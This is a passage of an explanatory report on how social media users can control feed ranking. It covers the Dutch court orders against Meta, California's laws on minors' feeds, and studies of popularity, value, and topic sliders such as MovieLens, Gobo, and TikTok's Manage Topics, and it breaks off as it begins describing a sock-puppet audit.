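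Bits of Freedom wanted the changes in place before the Dutch election of 29 October. Meta argued that any order should lapse after the election and that it would need six to twelve months to comply. Fabbri points out that, taken together, these arguments meant the order would lapse before Meta had to do anything. The court rejected both, but Meta obtained an extension to 31 December and introduced the new interface on 6 January 2026. Most Dutch users can now choose between the profiled feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they follow, according to EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom*.

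Meta appealed, but one working day before the hearing it withdrew its objections to the substance of the ruling and mainly disputed whether the case had been urgent. On 10 March 2026 the appeal court upheld the orders and doubled the maximum total penalty to €10 million. The rulings so far come from a fast-track procedure, and Meta has not accepted the court's reading of the law. The business news site PYMNTS quotes a spokesperson as saying the company is "confident in our compliance with the DSA" and will bring "full scale" proceedings.

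Bits of Freedom took months to check whether Meta was complying with the orders. *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (Bits of Freedom, 2026) describes repeated tests of the apps, which the group found difficult because Meta introduced the changes in stages and showed different versions to different users. Two months after many people had received the new interface, at least 4% still had the old one. Meta attributed the delay to bugs and other technical problems. By 26 August 2026, the group had concluded that Meta appeared to be complying with all the orders. Because the group had a strong motive to look for faults, this is fairly good evidence that users' choice of feed now persists, but it doesn't show what data the non-profiled feed uses.

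Meta's appeal to the Dutch Supreme Court was still pending at that point. The court will decide whether the lower courts applied the law correctly, without reopening the facts. Fabbri expects that, if Meta wins, it may again give Dutch users the same version as the rest of the EU.

The orders protect only users in the Netherlands, but the reasoning could apply more widely. The Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the court had interpreted existing European rules and had not created a stricter national standard. As of July 2026, when Fabbri wrote, the European Commission, the main enforcer of the DSA for the largest platforms, had not issued detailed guidance on how such a control should work.

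### How many people switch

In 2023, 24% of participants in a paid study of active X users were already using the chronological feed. This is the closest we have to a published uptake figure, but it probably overstates uptake among X users in general, because people who chose the chronological feed tended to use X more often and the study recruited active users. The figure also relies on participants reporting their own setting correctly, and it leaves out anyone who had tried the chronological feed and switched back.

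The court case has made the chronological feed easier to find and keep, but Meta does not appear to have published how many Dutch users have chosen it since January 2026, or how many stay on it. Comparable figures also appear to be missing for the other services that must offer a non-profiled option. In August 2025 the Commission invited bids for research into topics including how often people switch to a recommender without profiling.

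### Changing the default for minors

Changing the default also affects people who never open the settings. Some US states have begun to do this for minors, and California has gone furthest among the cases whose status is clear in late 2026.

California's Senate Bill 976 requires platforms to get a parent's permission before showing a minor a personalised feed. Otherwise, the minor gets a feed without personalised recommendations. Meta, TikTok and Google asked a federal court to block these provisions, and the judge refused on 5 August 2026. According to PPC Land's *Meta and TikTok lose as judge finds minors feeds are not protected* (2026), he reasoned that the ranking systems express no message of their own and so are not constitutionally protected as free speech. MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reports that later that month he also declined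 to suspend the provisions during the companies' appeal. In October the state was defending the law before the federal appeals court. Mackey (2026), a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposes the law, argues in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights* that it also violates teenagers' own right to receive speech.

A second California law, Assembly Bill 1709, goes further than setting a default. The governor signed it on 10 September 2026, and from 1 January 2027 it will bar covered platforms from giving anyone under 16 a personalised feed, according to Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that sponsored it. It also covers autoplay.

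Meta's $17 billion settlement with US states in August 2026 takes the milder approach, in which teenagers or their parents have to switch personalised ranking off themselves. According to Netkwesties' *Meta betaalt miljarden in Trump-land en past apps aan*, users under 18 will be able to choose a non-personalised feed, and parents will be able to make a chronological feed the default.

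## Sliders that change ranking weights

A weight slider changes how much one part of the ranking formula counts, whereas picking an algorithm from a menu or switching personalisation off replaces the whole ranking. When Mira used a slider to raise the weight of likes from 2 to 4, her friend's holiday video moved from second place to first, although none of the predictions had changed.

### How a small weight reorders a list

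MovieLens, the film site that let its users choose among four recommenders, also tested a control of this kind. In *Putting Users in Control of Their Recommendations*, Harper, Xu and colleagues (2015) wanted users to be able to correct a recommender directly. In Harper's own example, Pandora seemed to choose songs as if he liked only the most popular music, while Spotify seemed to choose them as if he liked only obscure music. He could skip songs or give them a thumbs-up, but he couldn't tell either service to choose more or less popular ones.

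On MovieLens, users could press a button for more popular or less popular films, and the list changed immediately. The recommender used this formula:

ranking score = w0 × predicted rating + w1 × popularity + w2 × age

Either w1 or w2 was always zero, so a user adjusted popularity or age but not both. The recommender converted each input to a percentile before adding them. A popularity of 0.95, for example, means a film is more popular than 95% of the others. Without this step, the formula would be adding star ratings to years, and the weights would be hard to compare.

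Suppose the weight on popularity is w and the weight on the predicted rating is 1 − w. Film A has a percentile of 0.99 for its predicted rating and 0.40 for popularity. Film B has 0.97 and 0.95. Their scores are:

- Film A: 0.99 × (1 − w) + 0.40 × w = 0.99 − 0.59w
- Film B: 0.97 × (1 − w) + 0.95 × w = 0.97 − 0.02w

The scores are equal when 0.57w = 0.02, which makes w about 0.035.

| Weight on popularity | Film A's score | Film B's score | Which ranks higher |
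|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 0.970 | A |
| 0.021 | 0.978 | 0.970 | A |
| 0.035 | 0.969 | 0.969 | Roughly level |
| 0.05 | 0.961 | 0.969 | B |

So a much more popular film can overtake one with a better prediction even when the prediction has more than 96% of the weight, because the films near the top of a list have almost the same prediction percentile. In a catalogue of 10,000 films, the hundred with the best predictions all fall between 0.99 and 1, but their popularity could be anywhere between 0 and 1. At a weight of 0.021, film B's advantage in popularity would make up for a gap of about 0.012 in the prediction, enough to move up about 120 places in that catalogue.

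Small weights also affect how many different films the site recommends across all users. When Harper and colleagues simulated a popularity weight of 5%, that number fell from 14,500 to 6,800, because different people's lists filled up with the same popular films.

This makes an ordinary slider awkward to use. If it ran from 0% to 100% popularity, the first few percent would replace much of the list, and most of the remaining range might change little. Harper and colleagues instead made each click replace four films, using a binary search to find the right weight. Suppose a user with a popularity weight of zero clicks for more popular films. The recommender might first try a weight of 0.04, which would replace ten of the 24 films on the list. That is too many, so it halves the weight to 0.02, which would replace six, and then to 0.01, which would replace only three. It then tries 0.015, midway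 between the last two, which replaces four, and shows the user that list. The next click would again replace four films, though the weight might change by a larger or smaller amount.

### What MovieLens users chose

Harper and colleagues invited 2,023 MovieLens users to try the controls. They analysed how 168 people used them and what 148 people said in a survey. Of the 168, 85% settled on a list other than the original. The median popularity weight was 0.021, yet the median user replaced 12 of the 24 films, the equivalent of three clicks in one direction.

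Participants said the adjusted list was more helpful for finding films to watch, fitted their preferences better and had a more appropriate level of popularity than the original. Most wanted more popular films, but a minority wanted more obscure ones. Some changed little of the list, while others changed nearly all of it. MovieLens couldn't have achieved the same result by changing its default, because no single setting would have suited everyone.

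Participants also rated the interface as hard to use, even though they mostly had to choose between more and less. They may have found it hard to decide whether each new list of 24 films was an improvement, especially if they hadn't heard of many of the films.

The 85% covers only the 168 people who took part, about 8% of those invited, so it doesn't measure uptake. Because they had agreed to try a new control, they were probably more interested in adjusting their recommendations than the average user. If nobody else touched the controls, about 7% of the people invited ended up with a different list.

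The survey results are also hard to interpret because there was no placebo group. Participants knew which list they had made, and may have preferred it for that reason. *The Illusion of Control* (2018) found that people were more satisfied with a feed that had controls, whether or not the controls worked. Harper and colleagues could have tested for this effect by giving some people buttons that swapped four films at random.

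A placebo effect would not easily explain why most people moved towards popular films, since random clicking should have gone in both directions. But it could explain some of the variety in their settings, because people who were unsure what they wanted might have stopped at different points by chance. Asking them to start again a week later would show whether they returned to roughly the same setting.

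### Sliders for values

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, also tested a weight control, using posts from X and hiding which feed the control had produced. Their sliders covered 19 values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. A language model scored each post from 0 to 6 for how strongly it expressed each value. The user gave each value a weight between −1 and 1, and a post's ranking score was the sum of its value scores, each multiplied by the user's weight for that value. If tradition had a weight of 1 and personal security a weight of 0.25, a post would need to express personal security four times as strongly as another post expressed tradition for the two to rank equally.

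In July 2025, 250 US users of X adjusted the sliders on their own feeds. They then saw four pairs of unlabeled feeds with new posts. In each pair, one feed followed their settings and the other followed X's ranking. Participants had to pick the one that matched their settings.

People who had changed one slider correctly identified their feed in 72.6% of comparisons, and people who had changed more than one did so in 61.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. If participants guessed whenever they didn't recognise their feed, they recognised it in about 45% of comparisons after changing one slider and 23% after changing several. This difference comes from an exploratory analysis, and the preplanned test for a steady decline as people changed more sliders was not significant. Accuracy seems to fall mainly at the second slider, when people have to think about how two values combine.

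Some values were much easier to recognise than others. In an earlier experiment with 141 people, the researchers ranked each feed by a single value that the participant had rated highly in a questionnaire. Participants picked the right feed 89.7% of the time for caring but only 47.1% for "interpersonal conformity", which means avoiding upsetting or harming other people. If the language model applies a label differently from how the user would, moving the slider may not do what the user expects.

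The researchers asked which feed matched the settings, so the results show that the control changes the feed. They don't show whether people preferred the new feed to X's.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also compared the order of posts in the two feeds for people who could move all 19 sliders. The average correlation was 0.06, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. They conclude that X's ranking does not reflect the values users want to see. The low correlation is weak evidence for this, because their formula used X's order only to break ties. Even arbitrary slider settings could have produced an order that had little to do with X's. In the MovieLens formula, by contrast, the median user left about 98% of the weight on the predicted rating.

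In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) tried a much longer list of values. Their browser extension for X has 78, drawn from six sources in psychology and research on online platforms. It collects about 70 posts at a time from the user's algorithmic feed, scores them with a language model, and reorders them after five to ten seconds. Like the 19 sliders, it can only rearrange posts that X has already selected.

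In an experiment with 257 people, 44 had access to all 78 values and the others had a shorter list from one of the six sources. On average, those with the full set gave weights to 48.9% of the values, or about 38, and re-ranked their feeds 6.5 times. This was a lot of adjustment for a session with about ten minutes of free use, but the extension suggested values to start with, and the participants were paid to try it. Someone with 38 active weights would struggle to work out which one had moved a particular post.

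One participant in a smaller interview study did trace a side effect. After choosing some values, this person saw a lot of political posts and gave negative weights to values that seemed to have caused them. Political posts then became much less prominent. This trial and error was possible because the feed responded immediately. It would be harder on a service where changes took days to appear.

The designer still decides which sliders exist. When Kolluri and colleagues asked people with the shorter lists what was missing, 65.5% of the 84 answers that named a missing value matched one of the 78 values in the full list. The rest included wealth and specific identities such as queerness. Young adults interviewed for *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) suggested value sliders, but the researchers warn that a fixed set could go out of date and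 steer people towards the designers' idea of a good feed.

### Sliders that hide posts or set quotas

Some sliders look like weight controls but work differently. Gobo, an open-source website from the MIT Media Lab, combined posts from a user's Twitter and Facebook accounts into one feed and added its own controls. Facebook gave it access only to posts from public pages. The 2019 paper *Gobo*, by Bhargava, Chung and colleagues, describes eight controls, covering seriousness, rudeness, gender, politics, perspectives on technology, obscurity, brands and news about the 2020 US election.

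Gobo's rudeness slider used Perspective, a tool that scores how toxic a piece of text is. Moving the slider changed the range of acceptable scores, and Gobo hid posts outside that range. It hid even a post that narrowly missed the limit, whereas with a ranking weight the post's other qualities could have made up for its score. Errors in Perspective's scores therefore mattered most for posts near the limit.

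Gobo reduced this risk by showing users what it had hidden. It collapsed each hidden post and marked it with the icon of the control responsible. Users could also open a list of all hidden posts, or click "Why am I seeing this?" to see how each control had evaluated a post. Other controls added posts. The politics control, for instance, could add posts from media accounts the user did not follow, on the American left, right or centre.

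Bhargava and colleagues sent a survey to all of Gobo's registered users and received 137 responses. Gobo had more than 7,000 registered users by the time of publication, so if most had joined before the survey, only about 2% replied. About 65% of the respondents' biggest complaints about social media feeds concerned a lack of control, which is unsurprising because they had signed up for a tool that offered more of it. Respondents also said they got more explanation of their feeds than they had expected, and one had become "more reflective about what is showing up". The published results do not show which sliders people moved, how many posts disappeared or whether people kept using Gobo.

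A newer tool, Braids.social, combines feeds from Mastodon, a social network made up of many independently run servers. It labels each post with its source and has sliders that set how many posts come from each source. Mastodon itself has separate feeds for posts from accounts and hashtags the user follows, posts from everyone on the user's own server, and posts trending across the wider network. *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 11 people before the tool was built. Most liked chronological order, but they found some of the broader feeds overwhelming, and several thought an algorithm could be useful after a long absence.

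Each source has a slider with four positions: "None", "Low", "Medium" and "High Priority". The tool treats these as 0, 1, 2 and 3 and divides 40 posts among the sources in proportion. If someone sets followed content to High, trending posts to Medium and local posts to Low, the levels add up to 6, so the tool requests 20 followed posts, 13 trending posts and 6 local ones, rounding down.

The result depends on the sliders' relative settings. If only one source is switched on, Low and High both produce 40 posts from it. Setting two sources to Medium produces the same feed as setting both to High.

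Ten other people tried the tool in 30-minute interviews. One task was to get twice as many posts from a particular account as trending posts. According to the published code, they needed to set the account to Medium and trending posts to Low, but nobody did.

| Setting for the account | Setting for trending posts | Posts requested from the account | Trending posts requested | People who chose it |
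|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 30 | 10 | 7 |
| High | Medium | 24 | 16 | 3 |
| Medium | Low | 26 | 13 | 0 |

The figures assume that every other source is set to None. Participants generally called the sliders intuitive, but some were unsure how the levels translated into posts. One thought the step from Medium to High would be bigger than the one from Low to Medium, though the steps are equal in the code. A label such as "26 posts from this account, 13 trending" would remove most of this uncertainty.

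The order of the posts caused a different problem. One participant set trending posts to High and followed content to Low, and was surprised to see several followed posts in a row near the top. The way the code mixes posts may explain this. It requests 30 trending posts and 10 followed ones, then repeatedly picks a source at random and takes that source's newest post. If each source is equally likely to be picked, about half the posts at the top of the feed will be followed posts until those run out, and the rest will be trending. The slider changes the total as intended, but someone who reads only the first ten posts may hardly notice. Liu and colleagues recommend putting more of the highest-priority posts at the top.

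When the ten participants set up a feed for themselves, nine put followed content on High, and the tenth put both followed content and trending posts on Medium. Under the code's formula, followed content made up between half and three quarters of the posts each person requested. People mostly used the sliders to add a little variety to what they had already chosen. They also imagined changing the mix when they were short of time or in the mood to explore, but nobody used the tool long enough to show whether they would.

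### The effort of adjusting weights

Weight controls ask more of a person than sorting a list does. Jin, Cardoso and Verbert (2017), in *How Do Different Levels of User Control Affect Cognitive Load*, measured the difference with 90 Spotify users. Their music recommender had three levels of control:

- At the low level, people could only sort the recommended songs.
- At the middle level, they could also choose which artists, songs or genres the recommender started from.
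- At the high level, they could also change the weight of each of these inputs.

Everyone tried all three levels in a mixed order. After each level, they rated the recommended songs from 1 to 5 and answered a standard questionnaire about mental effort, frustration and other demands. Its scores range from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more effort. Each of the three groups of 30 participants used a different recommender.

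| Recommender | Effort: low, middle, high control | Song score: low, middle, high control |
|---|---|---|
| Based on favourite artists, songs and genres | 31, 46, 57 | 2.08, 2.95, 3.49 |
| Based on artists related to those followed | 30, 39, 50 | 2.41, 2.92, 3.54 |
| Equal mix of the two | 34, 46, 52 | 2.59, 3.21, 3.27 |

More control took more effort in every group, and people also gave the resulting songs higher scores. With the mixed recommender, though, adding weights to the other controls hardly changed the score. Most of the improvement came from letting people choose the inputs. Jin and colleagues suggest that people may have given lower scores at the low level of control because they could not change the inputs at all.

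In the task with every control available, weight changes made up only 12% to 21% of participants' interactions, while sorting and rating made up more than half. The weights may still have been helpful, since one good adjustment might be enough, whereas rating 20 songs takes at least 20 clicks.

The researchers conclude that people with more experience of recommenders are more likely to adjust weights, but the published percentages support this only slightly. Of the participants who wanted to use the weight controls, 91.1% had experience with recommenders, compared with 86.7% of all participants.

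Because each level included the controls below it, the 2017 study could not separate the effect of weights from the effect of having more controls. *Effects of Personal Characteristics on Music Recommender Systems* (Jin, Tintarev and Verbert, 2018) separated them by testing all eight combinations of three controls: removing and reordering songs, choosing the inputs, and changing the weights. Each of the 240 participants got one combination and made a playlist for an occasion such as a dance party.

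People who could only adjust the weights, or only choose the inputs, spent more mental effort and liked fewer songs. The two controls worked much better together, with less effort and more liked songs than their separate results would suggest. The group with all three controls liked the most songs, without a significant increase in effort.

A likely explanation is that weights are frustrating when the inputs are wrong. The recommender started with a person's three top artists, two top songs and top genre. Someone who had tired of one of those artists could lower that artist's weight, but needed the other control to replace the artist. A popularity slider avoids this problem because every film or song has some level of popularity.

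The 2018 study is less clear about whether weights alone are worse than no control. They appear worse in its statistical model, but this is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that people with no controls liked the fewest songs. The interface may also have made having a single control seem worse, because it showed the unavailable controls greyed out.

Participants with more musical knowledge and experience thought the recommendations were better, which led them to like more songs. But they also found it harder to choose between songs, which led them to like fewer. Their expertise did not significantly reduce the effort of using the controls. All participants had to spend at least ten minutes on the task, far longer than many people would spend adjusting a playlist at home.

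## Controls for seeing more or less of a topic

A topic control lets people ask for more or less of a subject, such as sport or cooking. Most people will find this easier to understand than a control over how much likes or popularity count. But the service still has to decide which items belong to the subject, how much more or less of it to show, and what to do when someone asks for fewer diet videos but keeps watching them to the end.

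The Dutch news readers who discussed topic sliders with Harambam and Makhortykh could not tell how the sliders related to what they had already read. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (Liu, Shivaram and colleagues, 2024) tested sliders that show users what the recommender is currently choosing for them. The researchers wanted to know whether people would use the sliders to get out of a filter bubble, a feed that rarely shows people anything outside their existing views.

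### An experiment with political news

Between September and December 2021, Liu and colleagues recruited US voters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They excluded 44 of the 146 participants for failing attention checks, which left 51 in each of two groups. Participants read political articles one at a time and voted each up or down, or skipped it, until they had voted on 30. This took about an hour and paid $15.

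One group had only the voting buttons, while the other also had a page with two sliders for each of 11 topics, such as abortion, guns, immigration and taxes. One slider set how much of the news was about the topic, and the other set the political stance of that news.

The articles came from 41 news sources. AllSides, a media-rating site, scored each source from −2 (extreme liberal) to +2 (extreme conservative), and the researchers sampled an equal number of articles for each of the five scores.

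Before reading, participants rated their interest in each topic and their agreement with a statement about it, such as "Gun laws should be stricter than they are today." The recommender used these answers to build a starting profile and create artificial votes. For someone with a strongly liberal position on guns, it counted 25 extreme liberal articles about guns as up-votes and 25 extreme conservative ones as down-votes. It trained a statistical model on the words in these articles to predict which others the person would like, and updated the model after every real vote.

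The ranking score combined the model's prediction with the profile:

s = λ·s_r + (1 − λ) × (Sim(u_t, a_t) + Sim(u_s, a_s)) / 2

- s is the article's ranking score.
- s_r is the predicted probability that the user will vote the article up, judging by its words.
- λ is the weight on that prediction. The researchers set it to 0.4, leaving 0.6 for the profile.
- u_t lists the user's interest in each of the 11 topics.
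- a_t has a 1 for each topic the article covers and a 0 for the others.
- u_s lists the user's stance on each topic, from −2 to +2.
- a_s lists the article's stance on each topic.
- Sim is cosine similarity, a measure of whether two lists point in the same direction. To calculate it, multiply the matching entries, add up the results, and divide by the lengths of the two lists. (A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.) The answer is 1 if the lists have the same proportions, 0 if they have nothing in common and −1 if they are opposites.

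Suppose a reader cares only about guns, with an interest of 4 and a stance of −1.6, and taxes, with an interest of 3 and a stance of +1.2. The other nine entries are zero. Article A is a liberal piece about guns with a stance of −1, and article B is a conservative piece about taxes with a stance of +1.

The interest list has a length of √(4² + 3²) = 5, so the topic match is 4/5 = 0.8 for article A and 3/5 = 0.6 for article B. The stance list has a length of 2, which gives stance matches of 1.6/2 = 0.8 and 1.2/2 = 0.6. If the model predicts an up-vote with a probability of 0.5 for A and 0.7 for B, the scores are:

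- Article A: 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (0.8 + 0.8)/2 = 0.68
- Article B: 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.64

Now suppose the reader asks for more about taxes and the interests become 3 and 4. The topic matches swap, so A's score falls to 0.62, B's rises to 0.70, and B now ranks first.

The formula separates liberal articles from conservative ones, but it can't separate moderate articles from extreme ones when they cover only one topic, as about nine in ten did. If article A had a stance of −2 instead of −1, its score would still be 0.68, because cosine similarity ignores the size of an entry when it is the only one. If the software follows the published formula, someone who asks for milder liberal coverage of guns will mostly get more centrist and conservative articles mixed in with the same liberal ones.

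### How a slider position becomes a target

The recommender calculated the numbers in the profile, and users did not set them directly. It ranked all the available articles, took the top 200, and placed each slider based on those articles. If 20 of the 200 articles were about taxes, the interest slider for taxes stood at 10%. The stance slider showed the average stance of those 20 articles.

When the user moved a topic's slider, the new position became the target for that topic's share of the top 200 articles. If the user dragged taxes from 10% to 20%, the recommender would use a binary search, as MovieLens did, to find an interest value that put about 40 articles about taxes in the top 200.

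The researchers used 200 articles because 11 topics and five stances make 55 combinations, and a much shorter list might have left out many of them. But participants voted on only 30 articles. The top 200 could meet the target exactly even if the first few articles did not. Similarly, a slider in the Mastodon tool Braids.social could change the feed as a whole without changing the top.

This design shows users the result of each change, which most topic controls do not. It also made some of the experiment's findings easier to produce, because Liu and colleagues judged the sliders by comparing the top 200 articles at the start and end of the session, and the stance sliders set the average stance of those same articles. A change in the average confirms that people moved the sliders and that the search worked, but it doesn't establish that they read different news.

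The experiment also can't measure how many people would use the sliders without being prompted. Participants could open the slider page at any time through a link, but the system also sent them there after every fifth vote and after three down-votes in a row.

### Less extreme news, but no more variety

The researchers measured extremeness as the average distance of the top 200 articles from the political centre, on a scale from 0 to 2. It fell by 0.20 with the sliders and by 0.08 without them. The researchers also split participants into thirds by how extreme their articles were at the start.

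| Extremeness at the start | Change with sliders | Change without sliders | Difference | One-tailed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −0.20 | −0.08 | −0.12 | 0.103 |
| Low | +0.15 | −0.12 | +0.28 | 0.034 |
| Medium | −0.43 | −0.12 | −0.31 | 0.023 |
| High | −0.40 | −0.01 | −0.39 | 0.024 |

(The last two figures in the column without sliders follow from the published differences. The +0.28 reflects rounding.)

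Among people who started with medium or high extremeness, extremeness fell much more with the sliders than without them. Among those who started low, it rose with the sliders and fell without them. Across all participants, the difference between people with and without sliders was small enough to be due to chance.

The results for the thirds are weaker than they look. Each third had 34 people, or about 17 per group. The p-values come from one-tailed tests, which count only differences in one direction as evidence. Such tests make sense when researchers have predicted the direction, but Liu and colleagues expected the sliders to have mixed effects. Doubling the p-values to allow for both directions gives 0.068, 0.046 and 0.048, so the first is no longer below the usual threshold of 0.05 and the other two barely are. No difference between the groups on any measure met the stricter threshold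 of 0.0125, which the researchers calculated to allow for running several tests.

Liu and colleagues suggest that people may be looking for a "sweet spot" of moderately partisan news. But people moving the sliders without much purpose could produce the same pattern, because someone who starts with nearly all articles at −2 can only move towards the centre, and someone who starts with nearly all centrist articles can only move away from it. A third group whose sliders started in random positions would help distinguish the two explanations, since people with a real preference should end up at the same settings wherever they start.

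Another difficulty is that the recommender's starting profiles had a liberal slant, although the sample had 47 Republicans and 35 Democrats. The average starting positions of the three stance groups were −1.9, −1.0 and +0.9. The researchers wonder whether the Republicans in their sample held unusually liberal views. The questionnaire may also have skewed the profiles, since agreeing with almost any of its statements counted as a liberal answer, and people in surveys tend to agree with what they read. The average stance moved 0.29 towards the conservative end with the sliders and 0.10 towards the liberal end without them. Some people who appeared to be leaving a filter bubble may have been correcting the recommender's wrong guess about their politics.

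Diversity fell by 0.17 with the sliders and 0.16 without them, on the researchers' scale from 0, when all 200 articles have the same stance rating, to 1, when each of the five ratings has an equal share. Among people who started with a middling level of diversity, it fell less with the sliders (0.12, compared with 0.27 without them). Among those who started with the most diversity, it fell more with the sliders (0.37, compared with 0.24).

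News can become less extreme and less varied at the same time. A list with equal numbers of articles at each of the five ratings has an extremeness of 1.2 and a diversity of 1. If the user replaces them all with centrist articles, both fall to 0. The sliders also gave people no way to ask for variety. A slider at 0 on taxes could mean 40 centrist articles, or 20 from the far left and 20 from the far right. Liu and colleagues considered letting users ask for both sides of a topic, but thought this could make the page overwhelming.

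### Whether the readers were happier

Participants with the sliders said they enjoyed the system less than those without them did. The researchers suggest that the slider page took extra effort, or that it led people to articles they disagreed with. Being sent back to the page every five votes may also have annoyed participants. A service could avoid this by leaving the sliders in a menu.

The votes showed no clear difference between the two versions. Between the first ten votes and the last ten, the share of up-votes rose slightly in both groups. It rose most for people who had disliked their first articles, with or without the sliders, and fell for people who had liked nearly all of them. Ten votes are a noisy sample, so some of this would happen even if nothing had changed. A person who gets several bad articles at the start will probably have better luck later.

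People with the 22 sliders felt they had learned more about how news recommenders work. But they were just as likely as the other group to agree that they had seen diverse political perspectives, even after looking at the slider page several times. In the group without sliders, agreement dropped substantially only after the questionnaire showed each person a chart of the stances of the articles they had read. The chart showed how the articles were distributed, whereas the sliders showed an average for each topic, which can hide that nearly all the articles come from one side. A chart may therefore be better than sliders at making people aware of a narrow feed.

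The news website Improve the News offered one slider for the left–right position of its sources and another for how close those sources were to the establishment. It encouraged readers to move the sliders occasionally to see how the other side covered a story. The left–right slider selected outlets, so the site didn't need to judge individual articles. Published tests of such controls in working news services are rare, and *Measuring the benefit of increased transparency and control in news recommendation* (2024) urges researchers to run more.

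### TikTok's Manage Topics

Topic controls on the big social media services reach far more people than any experiment has. TikTok began testing a page called Manage Topics with some users in August 2024, according to Social Media Today, and announced it more widely in June 2025 in *More ways to discover new content and creators you love* (2025). The page has a slider for each of about a dozen broad subjects. TechSpot lists creative arts, dance, fashion and beauty, food and drinks, health and fitness, humour, lifestyle, nature, pets, sports and travel, each with five levels. Indicator, a publication about online deception, also mentions current affairs.

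TikTok promises little about what the levels do. It says the settings "won't eliminate any topics entirely" but "can influence how often they're recommended" as a person's interests change. If sport makes up 20% of Mira's TikTok feed, the lowest setting could reduce it to 18% or to 1% and still fit that description. The control affects only the main For You feed, and Gamble, in *TikTok's New 'Manage Topics' Feature Lets Users Fine-Tune Their For You Feed*, adds that changes may take some time to show. Someone who moves a slider and sees three football videos in the next ten can't tell whether the setting is weak, slow or broken.

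The categories are also crude. Mira likes match highlights but is tired of transfer rumours, and the sports slider controls both. Turning it down to get rid of the rumours would also remove some of the highlights. TikTok has a separate keyword filter for excluding specific things.

In November 2025 TikTok announced a test of another slider on the same page, for AI-generated videos. TechSpot reports that TikTok had counted more than 1.3 billion of them. As with the other sliders, users can reduce these videos but can't remove them completely, according to TechRepublic's *New TikTok Features Let Users Decide How Much AI Fills Their Feed* (2025). Gamble's *TikTok Lets Users Control AI-Generated Content on Their For You Page* mentions that Pinterest has a similar control.

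A slider can only act on videos that the service has labelled correctly, and AI-generated videos are harder to label than cooking videos because many are designed to pass as real. Suppose 20 of every 100 videos in a feed are AI-generated and TikTok recognises 12 of them. A setting that halves the recognised ones removes 6 and leaves 14. The user would see fewer AI-generated videos, but might reasonably conclude that the slider does nothing. TikTok planned to add invisible watermarks to help it recognise AI-generated videos.

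### Instagram's Your Algorithm

Instagram's control, Your Algorithm, uses a language model to summarise the topics that its recommender has already inferred in a list. Users can edit the list by choosing what to see more or less of or by typing in new topics. According to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025), the feature launched for Reels videos in the United States on 10 December 2025, then expanded to the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed that June. A change in one place now applies to all three, and recommended posts can carry a label such as "From Running" that links to the settings.

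A service that accepts topics in a user's own words must identify what each post is about in far more detail than a dozen categories allow. Meta reported in its *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that a language model now analyses every public post in Instagram's Reels and main feed, including its topic and tone.

| | Liu and colleagues' news system | Manage Topics | Your Algorithm |
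|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | 11 political issues | About a dozen broad subjects | Inferred from activity, plus any that the user adds |
| What the user sets | A share of the top 200 articles and an average stance | One of five levels | More or less |
| What the page shows | The current share and stance | The chosen level | A summary of topics, without amounts |

The list of inferred topics may be useful even to people who don't change it, like the overview of past reading that the Dutch participants valued. It also lets people correct a specific mistake. If Mira watched two diet videos out of curiosity and "dieting" appeared on her list, she could remove it without knowing which videos put it there.

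A reporter testing the control for Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* added "snowboarding". When the reporter later opened Reels, the first clip was labeled as snowboarding but showed freestyle skiing. This is a promising sign that the control acts quickly, but one clip on one account could be a coincidence. The wrong label also shows why an outsider shouldn't measure changes in the feed by counting Instagram's own labels.

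The reporter also found that Instagram rejected "ads" as a topic to see less of, displaying a message that it had found no results. It accepted "sponsored content", though accepting a topic doesn't guarantee any effect. People can't ask for more posts from the accounts they follow, according to the headline of *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (Bell, 2026).

That restriction matters to many users. In June 2026 Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, showed prototypes that would bring Your Algorithm out of the settings, including a menu that appears when the user pulls down on the feed and "more" and "less" buttons beneath each video. The most popular replies asked Instagram to show people the accounts they follow, which its chronological feed already does, according to The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026). People who comment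 on an executive's post are not typical users, but their replies suggest that some of the demand for control is not about topics.

Meta has related controls on its other services. Meta's *User Control* (2026) lists a setting for whether its apps recommend political content, which is a topic control for a single subject. It also lists custom feeds on Threads, Meta's text-based network, where people can collect posts about topics they select. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that Facebook introduced a tool called Shape Your Feed and, in October 2026, added a chatbot prompt for adding and removing interests.

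### What the companies have disclosed

TikTok made its announcement after about ten months of testing but did not say how many testers had moved a slider or what happened to their feeds. Social Media Today's writer guessed that most people would not bother with the sliders.

Meta has given one figure, on its July 2026 call with investors. After describing Your Algorithm and then Shape Your Feed, its finance chief said early results showed "over 80% retention among users who engage with it". "It" probably means Shape Your Feed, but could cover both.

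The 80% retention figure leaves out everyone who never opened the tool, so it doesn't measure uptake. Facebook has more than 2 billion daily users. If 1% of 2 billion people tried the tool and 80% of them stayed, it would have 16 million users, or 0.8% of the total. If a quarter tried it and 80% stayed, it would have 400 million. Meta also didn't explain what it meant by retention. It could be the share of people who used the tool again, or the share who came back to Facebook, which would be high for almost any group of regular users.

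### How an audit could test a topic slider

No independent test of Manage Topics appears to have been published, and there is also little outside evidence on Your Algorithm. Researchers could use sock-puppet accounts to get a fairly clear answer about whether these controls work. In *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues have already audited how TikTok's feed responds to users, including when they press "Not interested".

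For the food slider on TikTok, the audit could work like this:

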